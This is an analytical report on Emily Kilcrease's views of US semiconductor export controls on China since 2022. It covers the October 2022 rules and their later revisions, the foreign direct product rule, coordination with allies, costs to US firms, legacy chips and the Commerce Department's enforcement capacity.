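# Emily Kilcrease's assessment of US semiconductor export controls on China since 2022

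## What did the controls change, and how did Kilcrease read them?

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions covered every buyer in China, civilian or military. Their official purpose was to hold back China's military modernisation, which draws on artificial intelligence (AI) and supercomputing, both of which need large numbers of fast chips. The US government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, then loosened some of them from 2025. Emily Kilcrease, an analyst of trade and national security policy, has assessed the controls since they appeared. She accepts their security purpose but questions how long they can work without allies, whether the government has the means to enforce them, and whether anyone is measuring their effects.

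Kilcrease directs the programme on energy, economics and security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. She was previously a civil servant. According to the biography published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, she started at the Interior Department and then oversaw the Commerce Department's work on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of US businesses for security risks. She then worked at the National Security Council and the Office of the US Trade Representative, where she led the office's work on investment screening and coordinated its policy on export controls. Her government experience is mostly in investment, and the biography lists no post in the bureau that writes the chip rules. She explained her view of those rules at length in *U.S. Economic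 Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, her January 2024 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. She testified in a personal capacity. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so her colleagues' opinions are not evidence of hers.

### Licences and the October 7 controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a company to get a licence before sending products, software or technical knowledge to a particular country or buyer, or for a particular use. The Commerce Control List names the items that may need a licence. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS often refuses. BIS reviews licence applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

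BIS also announces how it will review license applications. Exporters can expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" and a license under a "presumption of approval," while case-by-case review leaves the result open. These export controls are therefore seldom outright bans, and officials can change what reaches China by changing the licensing policy without changing the list of controlled items.

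The rules of 7 October 2022, which Kilcrease calls the October 7 controls, restricted several parts of the chip supply chain. They required licences for chips above a set level of performance, including the A100 and H100, the leading AI processors of the US firm Nvidia. They also covered other goods if the buyer meant them for a Chinese supercomputer. They restricted equipment for making advanced chips, because a country that cannot buy the best chips will try to make them. US citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if no US product was involved. BIS widened the limits on US persons in December 2024, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

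### The foreign direct product rule

BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to extend US controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment. A licence requirement on US exports alone would achieve little if Chinese companies could order equivalent chips from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. Kilcrease told the senators that people often cite the rule and often misunderstand it.

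BIS has written several foreign direct product rules, each for a particular set of products and for certain buyers or destinations. If a foreign factory makes one of these products using US software or a US machine of the specified kind, the product falls under US export law, even if it contains no US parts. The factory then needs a US licence to ship it to the buyers or destinations the rule covers. A separate "de minimis" rule deals with foreign goods that contain US components. US jurisdiction under the foreign direct product rules lasts only as long as the factory keeps using the US machine.

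Her example was Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but US and foreign companies could still sell it most foreign-made commercial goods from outside the United States, such as a Taiwanese chip with no US content. In 2020 BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for Huawei that applied to chips based on how they were made. Almost every chip factory in the world uses some US machine, and almost every chip designer uses some US design software. The rule therefore barred sales to Huawei of practically any chip, wherever it was made, and Huawei's supply fell drastically.

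The Biden administration expanded the use of the rule, which had at first looked like a one-time measure against a single company. It wrote far-reaching versions against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and then built the tool into the October 7 controls. As Kilcrease put it, "once a tool has been developed, governments tend to use it". She took this as a sign that administrations of both parties would now use it routinely. She was less sure that it worked. It is effective only in industries where nearly every factory uses US equipment, allies dislike having US law applied on their territory, and foreign chipmakers can escape it by replacing US machines. She asked Congress to give such rules priority in any evaluation of export controls.

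### From military buyers to a whole country

In her reading, the larger change was in who counted as a dangerous customer. Controls on goods with both civilian and military uses were traditionally meant to stop sales to armies and weapons makers while allowing ordinary trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS used to waive licence requirements even for Chinese military firms if the goods were for non-military purposes. It tightened that policy in 2020.

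The first Trump administration relied mainly on listing individual companies, which can restructure to get around controls. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government, and reportedly moved some of its research teams and design capabilities to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with US and foreign suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

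A country-wide control removes the need to keep up with such changes. Kilcrease told the Senate that the October 7 controls apply to all users in China and restrict technology according to how advanced it is, without trying to distinguish military from commercial purposes. She said the stark implication was that the United States had in effect declared China's further progress in these fields a national security risk, even where the use is civilian.

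She attributed the change to military-civil fusion, China's policy of merging its civilian and military sectors so that the whole economy can serve the modernisation of its armed forces. If a commercial laboratory may pass its work to the army, a licence officer cannot rely much on a buyer's assurance that it is a civilian company. She also cited Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who had said the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies that multiply a country's power.

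These are two different arguments, although her testimony doesn't separate them. Military-civil fusion matters because it makes civilian buyers hard to tell from military ones. On that argument, a sale would do no harm if the United States could verify that the customer's use was civilian. Sullivan's aim allows no such exception, because any advance by China narrows the US lead, whoever makes it. Her conclusion that progress itself had become the risk rests more on the second argument.

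The government's formal justification was narrower than her reading. Thomas Krueger, a CNAS colleague, noted in reactions to the October 2023 update collected by CNAS (2023) that BIS still based the rules on China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. Kilcrease inferred a broader purpose from the design of the controls. That inference is fair, since a rule that treats an online retailer and a missile laboratory alike is hard to explain by military use alone. Her phrase about all users needs some qualification, because BIS exempted some foreign-owned factories in China from certain controls in 2023. The Congressional Research Service records that the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix could receive designated US goods at their plants there without individual licences until the end of 2025.

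Kilcrease suggested that, if the United States was going to treat civilian progress as a threat, Congress should press the administration to state which sectors are suitable for country-wide controls. Semiconductors had been the focus so far, but officials seemed to be considering cloud computing and quantum technology too. The administration described its approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Kilcrease thought partner governments would need assurance that the yard would stay small before they supported more controls.

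She also found the policy inconsistent, because the Biden administration applied the new country-wide test to chips but the old military test to investment. President Biden's executive order on US investment in China prohibited investment in certain AI software only if its designers meant it exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. Hardly any AI system meets that description, and she expected the prohibition to block nothing.

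### The updates of 2023 and 2024

BIS announced its first large revision on 17 October 2023. The 2022 rules had relied partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, which matters because AI developers link thousands of them together. Nvidia responded to those rules with two processors for China, the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia brought them under the threshold by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

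The update replaced the communication threshold with one based on "performance density", which is a chip's processing performance divided by its silicon area. Tim Fist, another of Kilcrease's colleagues, explained in the CNAS reactions that if the rules limit the power of each chip, a buyer can combine more of the weaker ones into an equally strong system. A density measure can catch a small chip that does a lot of AI calculation for its size. Fist thought the method reasonable but saw a way around it. The formula counts the area of all the logic on the chip, so a designer could add circuits that do no AI work. Doubling the area this way would halve the density without changing performance.

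BIS also extended licence requirements to more countries from which chips might reach China, and to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. It widened the controls on chipmaking equipment too.

Kilcrease welcomed the update. She wrote in the CNAS collection that the 2022 rules had looked aggressive and risky, partly because the United States was acting alone. A year later, she saw closer alignment with key partners (the Netherlands and Japan had adopted controls on chipmaking equipment) and a better understanding of how to prevent legal circumvention. She listed the work that remained, starting with Chinese access to chips through cloud computing. She also warned that China would push harder into legacy chips, the older types that the controls largely do not restrict, and that the United States was poorly equipped to respond.

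Two days later she sounded less enthusiastic about the update. "I don't think that they shift the landscape as significantly" as the 2022 rules, she told *Foreign Policy* (Iyengar 2023, *Biden Turns a Few More Screws on China's Chip Industry*). She saw the earlier rules as a fundamental shift in policy and thought the administration had since backed away from it a little, at least in its rhetoric. The two comments are compatible, because she was praising how well the update was crafted while denying that it was a new policy.

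Nvidia soon adapted again after BIS controlled the A800 and H800. In November 2023, it announced the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which makes it well suited to running trained AI models.

The second revision came on 2 December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. It placed country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors. BIS (2024) issued it with a second rule on the Entity List. According to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), the two rules restricted 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three software tools, and added 140 Chinese companies to the list. BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, these helped extend the controls to South Korean firms operating in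 China.

Kilcrease has made no known comment on the December 2024 rules, but they relied more heavily on the foreign direct product rule, whose effects she had asked Congress to examine eleven months earlier.

### The rules in December 2026

The second Trump administration has kept the framework of the October 7 controls but changed what it licenses. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence. About three months later it reversed that decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether the government had the authority to take this share, because the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and a statute bars BIS from charging for licences.

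The H200 came next, a considerably stronger processor from the same generation as the H100. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review under security conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so the US government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

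The House Foreign Affairs Committee later published the approval figures. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, as Huamani and Rugaber (2026) reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

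BIS has returned to judging buyers of this class of chip one at a time, a practice that Kilcrease said the October 7 controls abandoned. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping the largest possible lead. It could fit the military-civil fusion argument if the review approved only buyers without military connections, but the Pentagon's findings on those four companies suggest otherwise. BIS replies that the January rule places significant extra security requirements on applicants.

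Approvals far outpaced deliveries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also holding up deliveries. In August it admitted the first ones under its own import licences, as James (2026) described in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Reuters noted that she gave no reason.

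The halt was Nvidia's own decision, and the licensing policy has not changed. On 16 November BIS restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits, as Huamani and Rugaber reported. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis dated 2 December 2026, mentions the withdrawal of H200 licences only as part of a scenario for tougher controls.

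## Can the controls last without allies, and what do they cost US industry?

Kilcrease set out her doubts about the US acting alone soon after the October 2022 rules. That December, she and the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman published *The Illusion of Controls* in *Foreign Affairs*. They thought chips showed how hard it is to turn economic interdependence into a weapon, especially in supply chains. They were answering a popular view that Washington had done this with its place in the chip supply chain, much as it uses the dollar's central role to cut people and governments off from the financial system.

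About a week later, in January 2023, she published *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* on the security website War on the Rocks. She called the controls a risky gamble. She wrote that they would certainly hurt China at first, because US firms dominated AI processor design and advanced chipmaking machinery, and China could not soon build equivalents. But the United States had given up the chance to keep China dependent and save that leverage for later, betting that damaging China's capabilities now was worth more. It had also acted without any other country's support. A large South Korean firm called the rules "painful", and European officials objected to Washington dictating export policy.

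### The case for allied controls

Kilcrease argues that US chokepoints exist because China depends on certain products from US companies that stay ahead of their rivals by innovating. She discussed this on *The Asia Chessboard*, a podcast of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, and told the Senate in 2024 that US firms must compete vigorously to keep their position. Innovation needs funding, and she described China as a market that had driven the growth of US technology companies for decades. Government money would not easily replace sales to China, since federal purchases make up less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron and Qualcomm, according to Lawfare.

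If Washington restricts only US firms, their foreign competitors have a strong commercial reason to take over the forbidden sales, a practice Kilcrease calls backfilling. The foreign direct product rule can stop some of this, but it applies to a foreign factory only while the factory uses US machines. She concluded that unilateral controls lose their effect over time and that controls last only if the other producer countries adopt similar ones. In the War on the Rocks article, she wanted officials to start with the most important chokepoints and the products that foreign firms could most easily replace.

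Kilcrease told the Senate that a unilateral control may work in the short term and is sometimes needed to get partners to act.

The argument fits chipmaking equipment better than AI processors. Dutch and Japanese firms compete with US toolmakers or sell machines that the Americans don't make, whereas no allied company offers an equivalent of Nvidia's best chips. Huawei is the most likely replacement for Nvidia, and allies can hold it back only by limiting the machines available to the factories that make its chips. *The End of Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a similar distinction. It credits the joint equipment controls with setting China back years but argues that the US chip restrictions have only sped up China's efforts to build its own industry.

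Allied controls prevent a Japanese company from taking a US company's customer, but the US company still loses the sale and the research money that came with it. Kilcrease accepted that some measures might be necessary despite a high cost. She suggested that the government could then use other policies to limit the damage to US competitiveness.

### The satellite precedent

Her main historical example is US controls on satellite technology. Europe did not adopt similar restrictions, and European firms helped China develop its satellites. She called such cases "the worst of both worlds", because the United States lost revenue and had little effect on China's progress.

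Congress tightened controls on satellite exports in a defence law for 1999. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2025), the US share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, then recovered to about half, mainly because of other policies on commercial space. European manufacturers advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning outside the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on military exports. This won them foreign customers, according to *H200*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

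The drop in market share probably overstates the controls' effect, since the starting figure comes from four years before the law. Direct losses were smaller. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a study in which companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only around 1% of total US space revenue.

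European companies could build a satellite without controlled US parts. But the most advanced chipmaking machines from ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, and Tokyo Electron, its Japanese counterpart, rely on components that only US firms make, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), Chris McGuire's testimony to a House subcommittee. McGuire worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. If he is right, Washington can stop backfilling in chipmaking equipment, which it could not do with satellites. It is unclear whether Washington can do so without driving allies away.

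### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

The Netherlands and Japan adopted controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Their participation mattered because the Dutch firm ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and the US firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research together hold 80–85% of the world market. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch government had withheld these machines from China since 2019, at the request of the first Trump administration. Japan's new rules covered 23 types of technology, while the Dutch list was short. Neither country named China as a country of concern, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*.

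Kilcrease (2025) said the agreement was a political success in *Choking on Export Controls?*, a July interview with War on the Rocks. Three governments had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the established export control bodies, to address a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and a clear security justification. The Biden administration had also built goodwill by working closely with Europe and Japan on sanctions against Russia. Yet she called the agreement "a single tactical victory" in a broader strategic contest. Japan and the Netherlands never matched every part of the US rules, and did not bar their citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories.

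McGuire said US companies have stopped maintaining equipment at China's advanced chip factories, but allied engineers still work on site at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and at Huawei. He thought China probably could not keep its deep ultraviolet lithography machines running without ASML's service. China's advanced production depends on these machines, which are one generation older than the extreme ultraviolet type. The Netherlands and Japan still allow sales of some of these machines to China. They also let their companies sell less advanced equipment to the advanced factories, which US firms may not supply at all, and most components to Chinese toolmakers.

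Some of these differences come from law. Kilcrease told the Senate that most partners can impose only the controls agreed in multilateral bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose rules do not single out any country. Partners also have smaller staffs and less intelligence to work with, and many see China as less of a threat. She described several remedies, including a new multilateral body for strategic controls and help for allies in strengthening their own laws. Partners doubted that new formal bodies would work.

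Allies also have money at stake. Hinrich Foundation's *The Need for Alliances in US Tech Denial Strategy* argues that it would make little sense for them to give up the Chinese market without assurances of other markets or places to manufacture. It also says that most allied governments saw the US tariffs of April 2025 as counterproductive. The United States also weakened the security justification that Kilcrease thought had helped to persuade allies. In June 2025, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, it lifted new controls and allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 in return for Chinese licences for rare earths. The Dutch government could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales to support controls that the United States is willing to trade away.

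During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom suffered from mistrust and violations despite highly favourable conditions. In the best-known case, the Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied machine tools to the Soviet Union. In frustration, Washington extended its controls to allied companies, which caused political crises in its alliances. China is also better than the Soviet Union was at absorbing the technology it obtains. This history supports Kilcrease's view that allies are necessary, but it gives little reason to think that their agreement would be enough.

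### What US firms have lost so far

US toolmakers still have a large market in China. In 2024 the three leading US companies sold over $20 billion of equipment there, according to McGuire, compared with more than $11.5 billion for ASML and $5.5 billion for Tokyo Electron. China accounted for about 40% of revenue at every major toolmaker. Much of this equipment was for making legacy chips, and some of it was bought to stockpile. Five Chinese factories that now face comprehensive US controls were among the thirty largest customers of every major US, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024.

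There is evidence of backfilling within those totals. McGuire cited a congressional investigation which found that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that US firms could not supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only half, so these customers at least doubled their share of the two companies' business in China.

This is close to what Kilcrease predicted, but the figure doesn't separate weaker controls from lost US business. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, and only Dutch and Japanese companies make the deep ultraviolet ones, so selling more of them to a restricted factory weakens the controls without taking a sale from a US competitor. China bought 90 of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines in 2024, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Tokyo Electron competes more directly with Applied Materials and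 Lam Research, so its share of the increase would be a better measure of lost US business.

Klement (2026), an investment writer, discusses a broader estimate from a European Commission study in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*. He puts the fall in US chip exports to China since 2020 at 22–36% and says other countries supplied the equipment instead. His conclusion that the bans simply moved profits from US companies to foreign ones goes too far, because US companies also supply China from subsidiaries abroad, and those sales don't count as US exports. McGuire said that until the December 2024 rules, such subsidiaries could sell certain equipment to some listed Chinese factories without a licence.

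Public figures show how much chip designers could lose more clearly than how much they have lost. Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, according to Lawfare. In 2025, companies based in China still accounted for almost half of Qualcomm's sales. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, warns that export restrictions and domestic subsidies together risk devastating the US chip industry. The record so far doesn't support a forecast that bleak, but it leaves out sales US firms would have made without the controls.

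Chinese toolmakers may also benefit. In 2023 they held 14% of their home market and 3.2% of the world market, after more than doubling their share since 2020. McGuire thought a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than a 90-nanometre chip, a type first sold in 2004. But more recently, Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, cited a February 2026 analysis in *American Affairs* which found that China's equipment industry had reached a maturity that seemed implausible a few years earlier.

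It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), points out that the Communist Party's drive for self-reliance is older than the chip rules. But the rules gave private Chinese companies their own reason to join in. As The Diplomat (2024) observed, a buyer that fears future restrictions may drop a US supplier even for products it can still legally buy.

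### Will foreign factories drop US machines?

Kilcrease's most serious warning about cost is that the controls could drive away customers outside China. A chipmaker in South Korea or Taiwan that wants to sell freely can replace its US machines with Dutch and Japanese ones, which puts its chips outside the foreign direct product rule. She called this designing out, and told the Senate that it is legal and foreseeable. US toolmakers could lose business worldwide because of rules aimed at China, and the rules would stop working.

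No well-documented case of this has emerged, but that is weak evidence against her because she expected the process to take years. CEPA's *Export Controls* quotes a similar complaint from European and US technology associations that the reach of US law gives European companies an incentive to avoid US technology.

McGuire considers designing out US technology "effectively impossible", but he is referring to toolmakers, whereas Kilcrease was thinking of chip factories and the equipment they use. The December 2024 rules cover a foreign-made machine if it contains any US content, or even one chip made with US equipment, and every modern machine contains such chips. A toolmaker would therefore have to remove US technology from the whole chip supply chain, which McGuire says no country except China is trying to do. A chip factory can reduce its use of US machines one purchase at a time, wherever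 a Dutch or Japanese alternative exists. That is also difficult, because some kinds of advanced equipment come only from US firms, but it does not require rebuilding the supply chain.

The 2024 rules have not really tested either view, because they exempt equipment from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. As evidence that the rules work, McGuire cites the fact that US toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese factories in the following three months. That shows US companies complied, but it is little evidence of how foreign companies would behave without the exemption.

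### Wessner and McGuire

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Charles Wessner of CSIS (2026) argues that the controls may delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership, and that the United States should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. *Balancing the Ledger*, the earlier CSIS analysis, argues that US firms that lose their share of the Chinese market have less money for research, which over time could weaken the lead that the controls are meant to protect. It also calls the idea that the allies can significantly slow China "a hypothesis—nothing more".

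In November 2026, an alleged Chinese espionage operation involving Nvidia's former chief executive led to calls for stricter limits on chips. Castro (2026) replied in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping restrictions could weaken US chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and he preferred targeted enforcement.

McGuire draws almost the opposite lesson from the gaps in the rules. He believes that the equipment controls have held China back and that tighter ones would work better. He would ban sales to China of all deep ultraviolet lithography equipment and all machines that process 300-millimetre silicon wafers, the size used for every advanced chip. He would also suspend the exemption for the 33 countries until each matches US controls. Washington used a similar method to build its export control coalition against Russia in 2022.

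Kilcrease shares McGuire's concern about gaps in allies' controls and Wessner's concern about innovation. Her warning that allies resent the US applying its law on their territory counts against McGuire's method. European governments had their own reasons to punish Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and many do not see China in the same way, so the Russian precedent is also less helpful than it looks.

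Much of the disagreement depends on how soon China can replace foreign machines. ASML's chief executive has said that China will need 10–15 years to match the company's most advanced technology. If that is right, McGuire's controls would delay China for a long time, which might justify the lost sales. If Chinese toolmakers are advancing faster, a ban would protect them from foreign competition in their home market. McGuire does not estimate in his testimony what his proposal would cost US firms. Most factories making 90-nanometre or newer chips use 300-millimetre tools, so the ban would remove a large part of the $20 billion in sales that has so far softened the effect of the controls.

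### The move into legacy chips

China can still buy most of what it needs to make older chips, so the controls steer its investment toward them. Kilcrease warned of this shift in October 2023 and told the Senate three months later that US policy on advanced chips had created "a structural incentive" for it. She blamed poor planning for the lack of a US response to the resulting imports, arguing that a proper economic security strategy would have foreseen this side effect.

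China made 34% of the world's mature chips (those of 28 nanometres or older) in 2023, and McGuire cited a projection of 47% by 2027. The United States makes 4%. Almost 60% of the mature-chip factories that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. The controls can't fully explain this expansion. McGuire compares it with China's rise in solar panels and batteries, industries that China came to dominate without any push from chip controls.

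Kilcrease thought export controls would probably be an ineffective remedy because China already has the technology to make these chips, but McGuire says that restricting equipment is the only way to slow the expansion. Kilcrease's point is convincing for existing factories. However, China still buys much of the machinery for new factories abroad, and knowing how to make a 28-nanometre chip is little use without the machines. Restricting equipment is becoming less useful as China imports more machines or learns to build them.

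Kilcrease listed tariffs, import restrictions, government purchasing rules and limits on US investment as possible responses. She was unsure whether any of them could slow China's growth in the world market without hurting the US economy. *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, from the Federation of American Scientists, favours Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. A tariff on chips imported on their own would miss most of the problem because many Chinese chips enter the country inside other products. To tax or ban those chips, US officials would need to know which ones are in an imported car part or washing machine, and the federation says officials' knowledge of supply chains would have to improve dramatically.

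## Can the Commerce Department enforce the controls?

Officials' limited knowledge of supply chains is also a problem for existing controls. In her January 2024 testimony, Kilcrease told senators that the Commerce Department had a strong legal framework for restricting exports, but she doubted that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the resources to monitor and enforce the new kinds of control it kept adding.

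### The budget

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had urged Congress to invest in export controls, saying that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier. Kilcrease cited the claim, but the figures she gave next don't support it. BIS's budget rose from $101 million in 2012, or about $133 million after adjusting for inflation, to $191 million in 2023, a real increase of about 44%.

She thought the increase made BIS look better funded than it was. Much of the money went to other duties, such as regulating imports of information technology, and some only covered inflation and mandatory pay rises. She did not say how much, so it is unclear from her figures whether spending on export controls rose or fell. Her figures are already adjusted for inflation, so inflation can't explain the 44% increase. Raimondo was wrong about the bureau as a whole, though she may have been roughly right about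 export control work.

Licence applications grew from an average of 24,000–31,000 a year in 2014–2015 to nearly 40,000 in 2020, a peak year. That growth of 29–67% was not obviously faster than the budget's. Applications are also a poor measure of enforcement work, because smugglers do not apply for licences. Kilcrease's case rests more on the duties BIS took on after 2020, when it had to enforce the sanctions on Russia as well as the chip rules on China. One official joked that the staff spent 100% of their time on Russia, another 100% on China and another 100% on everything else. She also said that controls on foreign-made goods require more officers stationed abroad.

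The administration asked for $222 million for 2024, but Congress kept the budget at $191 million that year and the next. It then provided $235 million for 2026. The $44 million increase is close to the $45 million that the Center for Strategic and International Studies had recommended for modernising the bureau's analysis and enforcement, but it must also cover three years of inflation and BIS's other duties. Kilcrease did not think money alone would be enough, and warned that doing more of what BIS already did would probably be ineffective.

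### Foreign goods, makers and buyers

Kilcrease said the foreign direct product rules are very difficult to investigate and enforce, because the goods, the maker and the buyer are all foreign. An exporter generally has to tell the US government when goods leave a US port, but a factory in Taiwan that ships chips to Malaysia does not. US investigators may have to ask for records from allied governments that dislike the rules.

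Investigators can usually assume that a chip factory uses some US equipment, but they have more trouble identifying the real customer. In October 2024 TechInsights, a private Canadian laboratory, took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which the 2020 rule barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC, which had apparently made the chip for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, stopped supplying that company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Huawei already had the chips by the time TechInsights made the discovery.

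BIS responded in January 2025 by shifting more of the burden of proof to chipmakers. A chipmaker must now presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest AI controls unless BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer, or the chipmaker can overcome the presumption in one of a few permitted ways. BIS narrowed those options in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Shifting the burden is a sensible answer to the problem Kilcrease described, because a chipmaker knows more about its customers than an official in Washington does, but it depends on the chipmaker being willing to question a paying customer.

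The Entity List has a different weakness. BIS must first identify the companies that belong on it. In December 2023 Kilcrease commented to Reuters on Brite Semiconductor, a Shanghai chip designer that BIS had left off the list. Reuters had found that Brite offered design services to Chinese military suppliers and still had access to US design software. One of its main shareholders was SMIC, which BIS had listed in 2020. A company that is not on the list can lawfully buy most US products, so Brite did not need to smuggle anything. To catch such cases, BIS needs people who can trace owners and customers through Chinese-language records. In January 2024 Kilcrease told the Senate that the government was often short of Mandarin speakers and technical experts.

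### What she would change

Several of Kilcrease's remedies are meant to give BIS better information. She suggested that Congress create offices at the Commerce and Treasury departments to evaluate export controls and investment screening. Treasury already had an office that studied the economic effects of sanctions, but no other economic security programme had an equivalent. For the foreign direct product rules, she wanted the evaluators to find out whether Chinese firms were obtaining chips illegally. Their findings would guide new controls and revisions of old ones. She also asked for full-time planning staff, because officials who deal with daily crises tend to put off long-term work.

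Kilcrease compared the intelligence support available to BIS with that of the committee that screens foreign investment, which receives a coordinated intelligence assessment of every transaction it reviews. Commerce had an analytic office to support enforcement, but she thought Congress should examine whether the department also had enough intelligence support for deciding on licences and writing new controls, including analysis of Chinese-language sources. She did not endorse a particular proposal for providing this support.

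Kilcrease wanted BIS to use industry's knowledge without depending on it. Companies often have the most current information about their products and can warn officials about unintended effects, but they also have a stake in what the rules restrict. She suggested that BIS pay for outside studies and subscriptions to business intelligence services. Congress could also order a complete review of the Commerce Control List. She questioned whether it reflected the technologies that now matter most for national security, and she thought a review led mainly by industry would be inadequate.

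Outside researchers cannot easily check BIS's work. Exporters must report every shipment to China of an item on the Commerce Control List, but BIS publishes very little of this data. Researchers use tariff codes instead, which don't match the export control categories. Kilcrease asked Congress to order a study of whether BIS could release more data, grouped or otherwise protected to avoid revealing business secrets. More data would make it easier to judge the cost of the controls and to see unusual changes in legal trade. It would help less with smuggling, since smugglers file false reports or none, and the data would mostly exclude trade between two foreign countries.

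Her technical proposals address smuggling more directly. AI researchers at CNAS had recommended $10–12 million for a registry of AI chips and a programme of random checks, and she cited their work as an example of money well spent. The registry would record who holds each chip, and inspectors would visit randomly chosen owners to see whether the chips were still there. If 5% of a large stock had disappeared, a random check of 100 chips would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% had disappeared, the same check would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none missing.

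She also said that Congress should consider on-chip mechanisms that track where advanced chips are in use. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Such a system could alert officials to a diversion without a visit to a foreign warehouse, but it would not reveal who was using a chip over a network.

### How much smuggling is there?

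Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. The June 2025 CNAS estimate is by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, not Kilcrease. Working from reported smuggling cases and other indirect evidence, they put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is getting better or worse from year to year.

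The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had entered China in 2025 despite the restrictions, according to MacKenzie in *ARI to Congress*, a statement from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. That is more than five times the annual budget of BIS at the time. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced US AI technology had reached China. Because he included legal routes, his statement doesn't show how much was smuggled.

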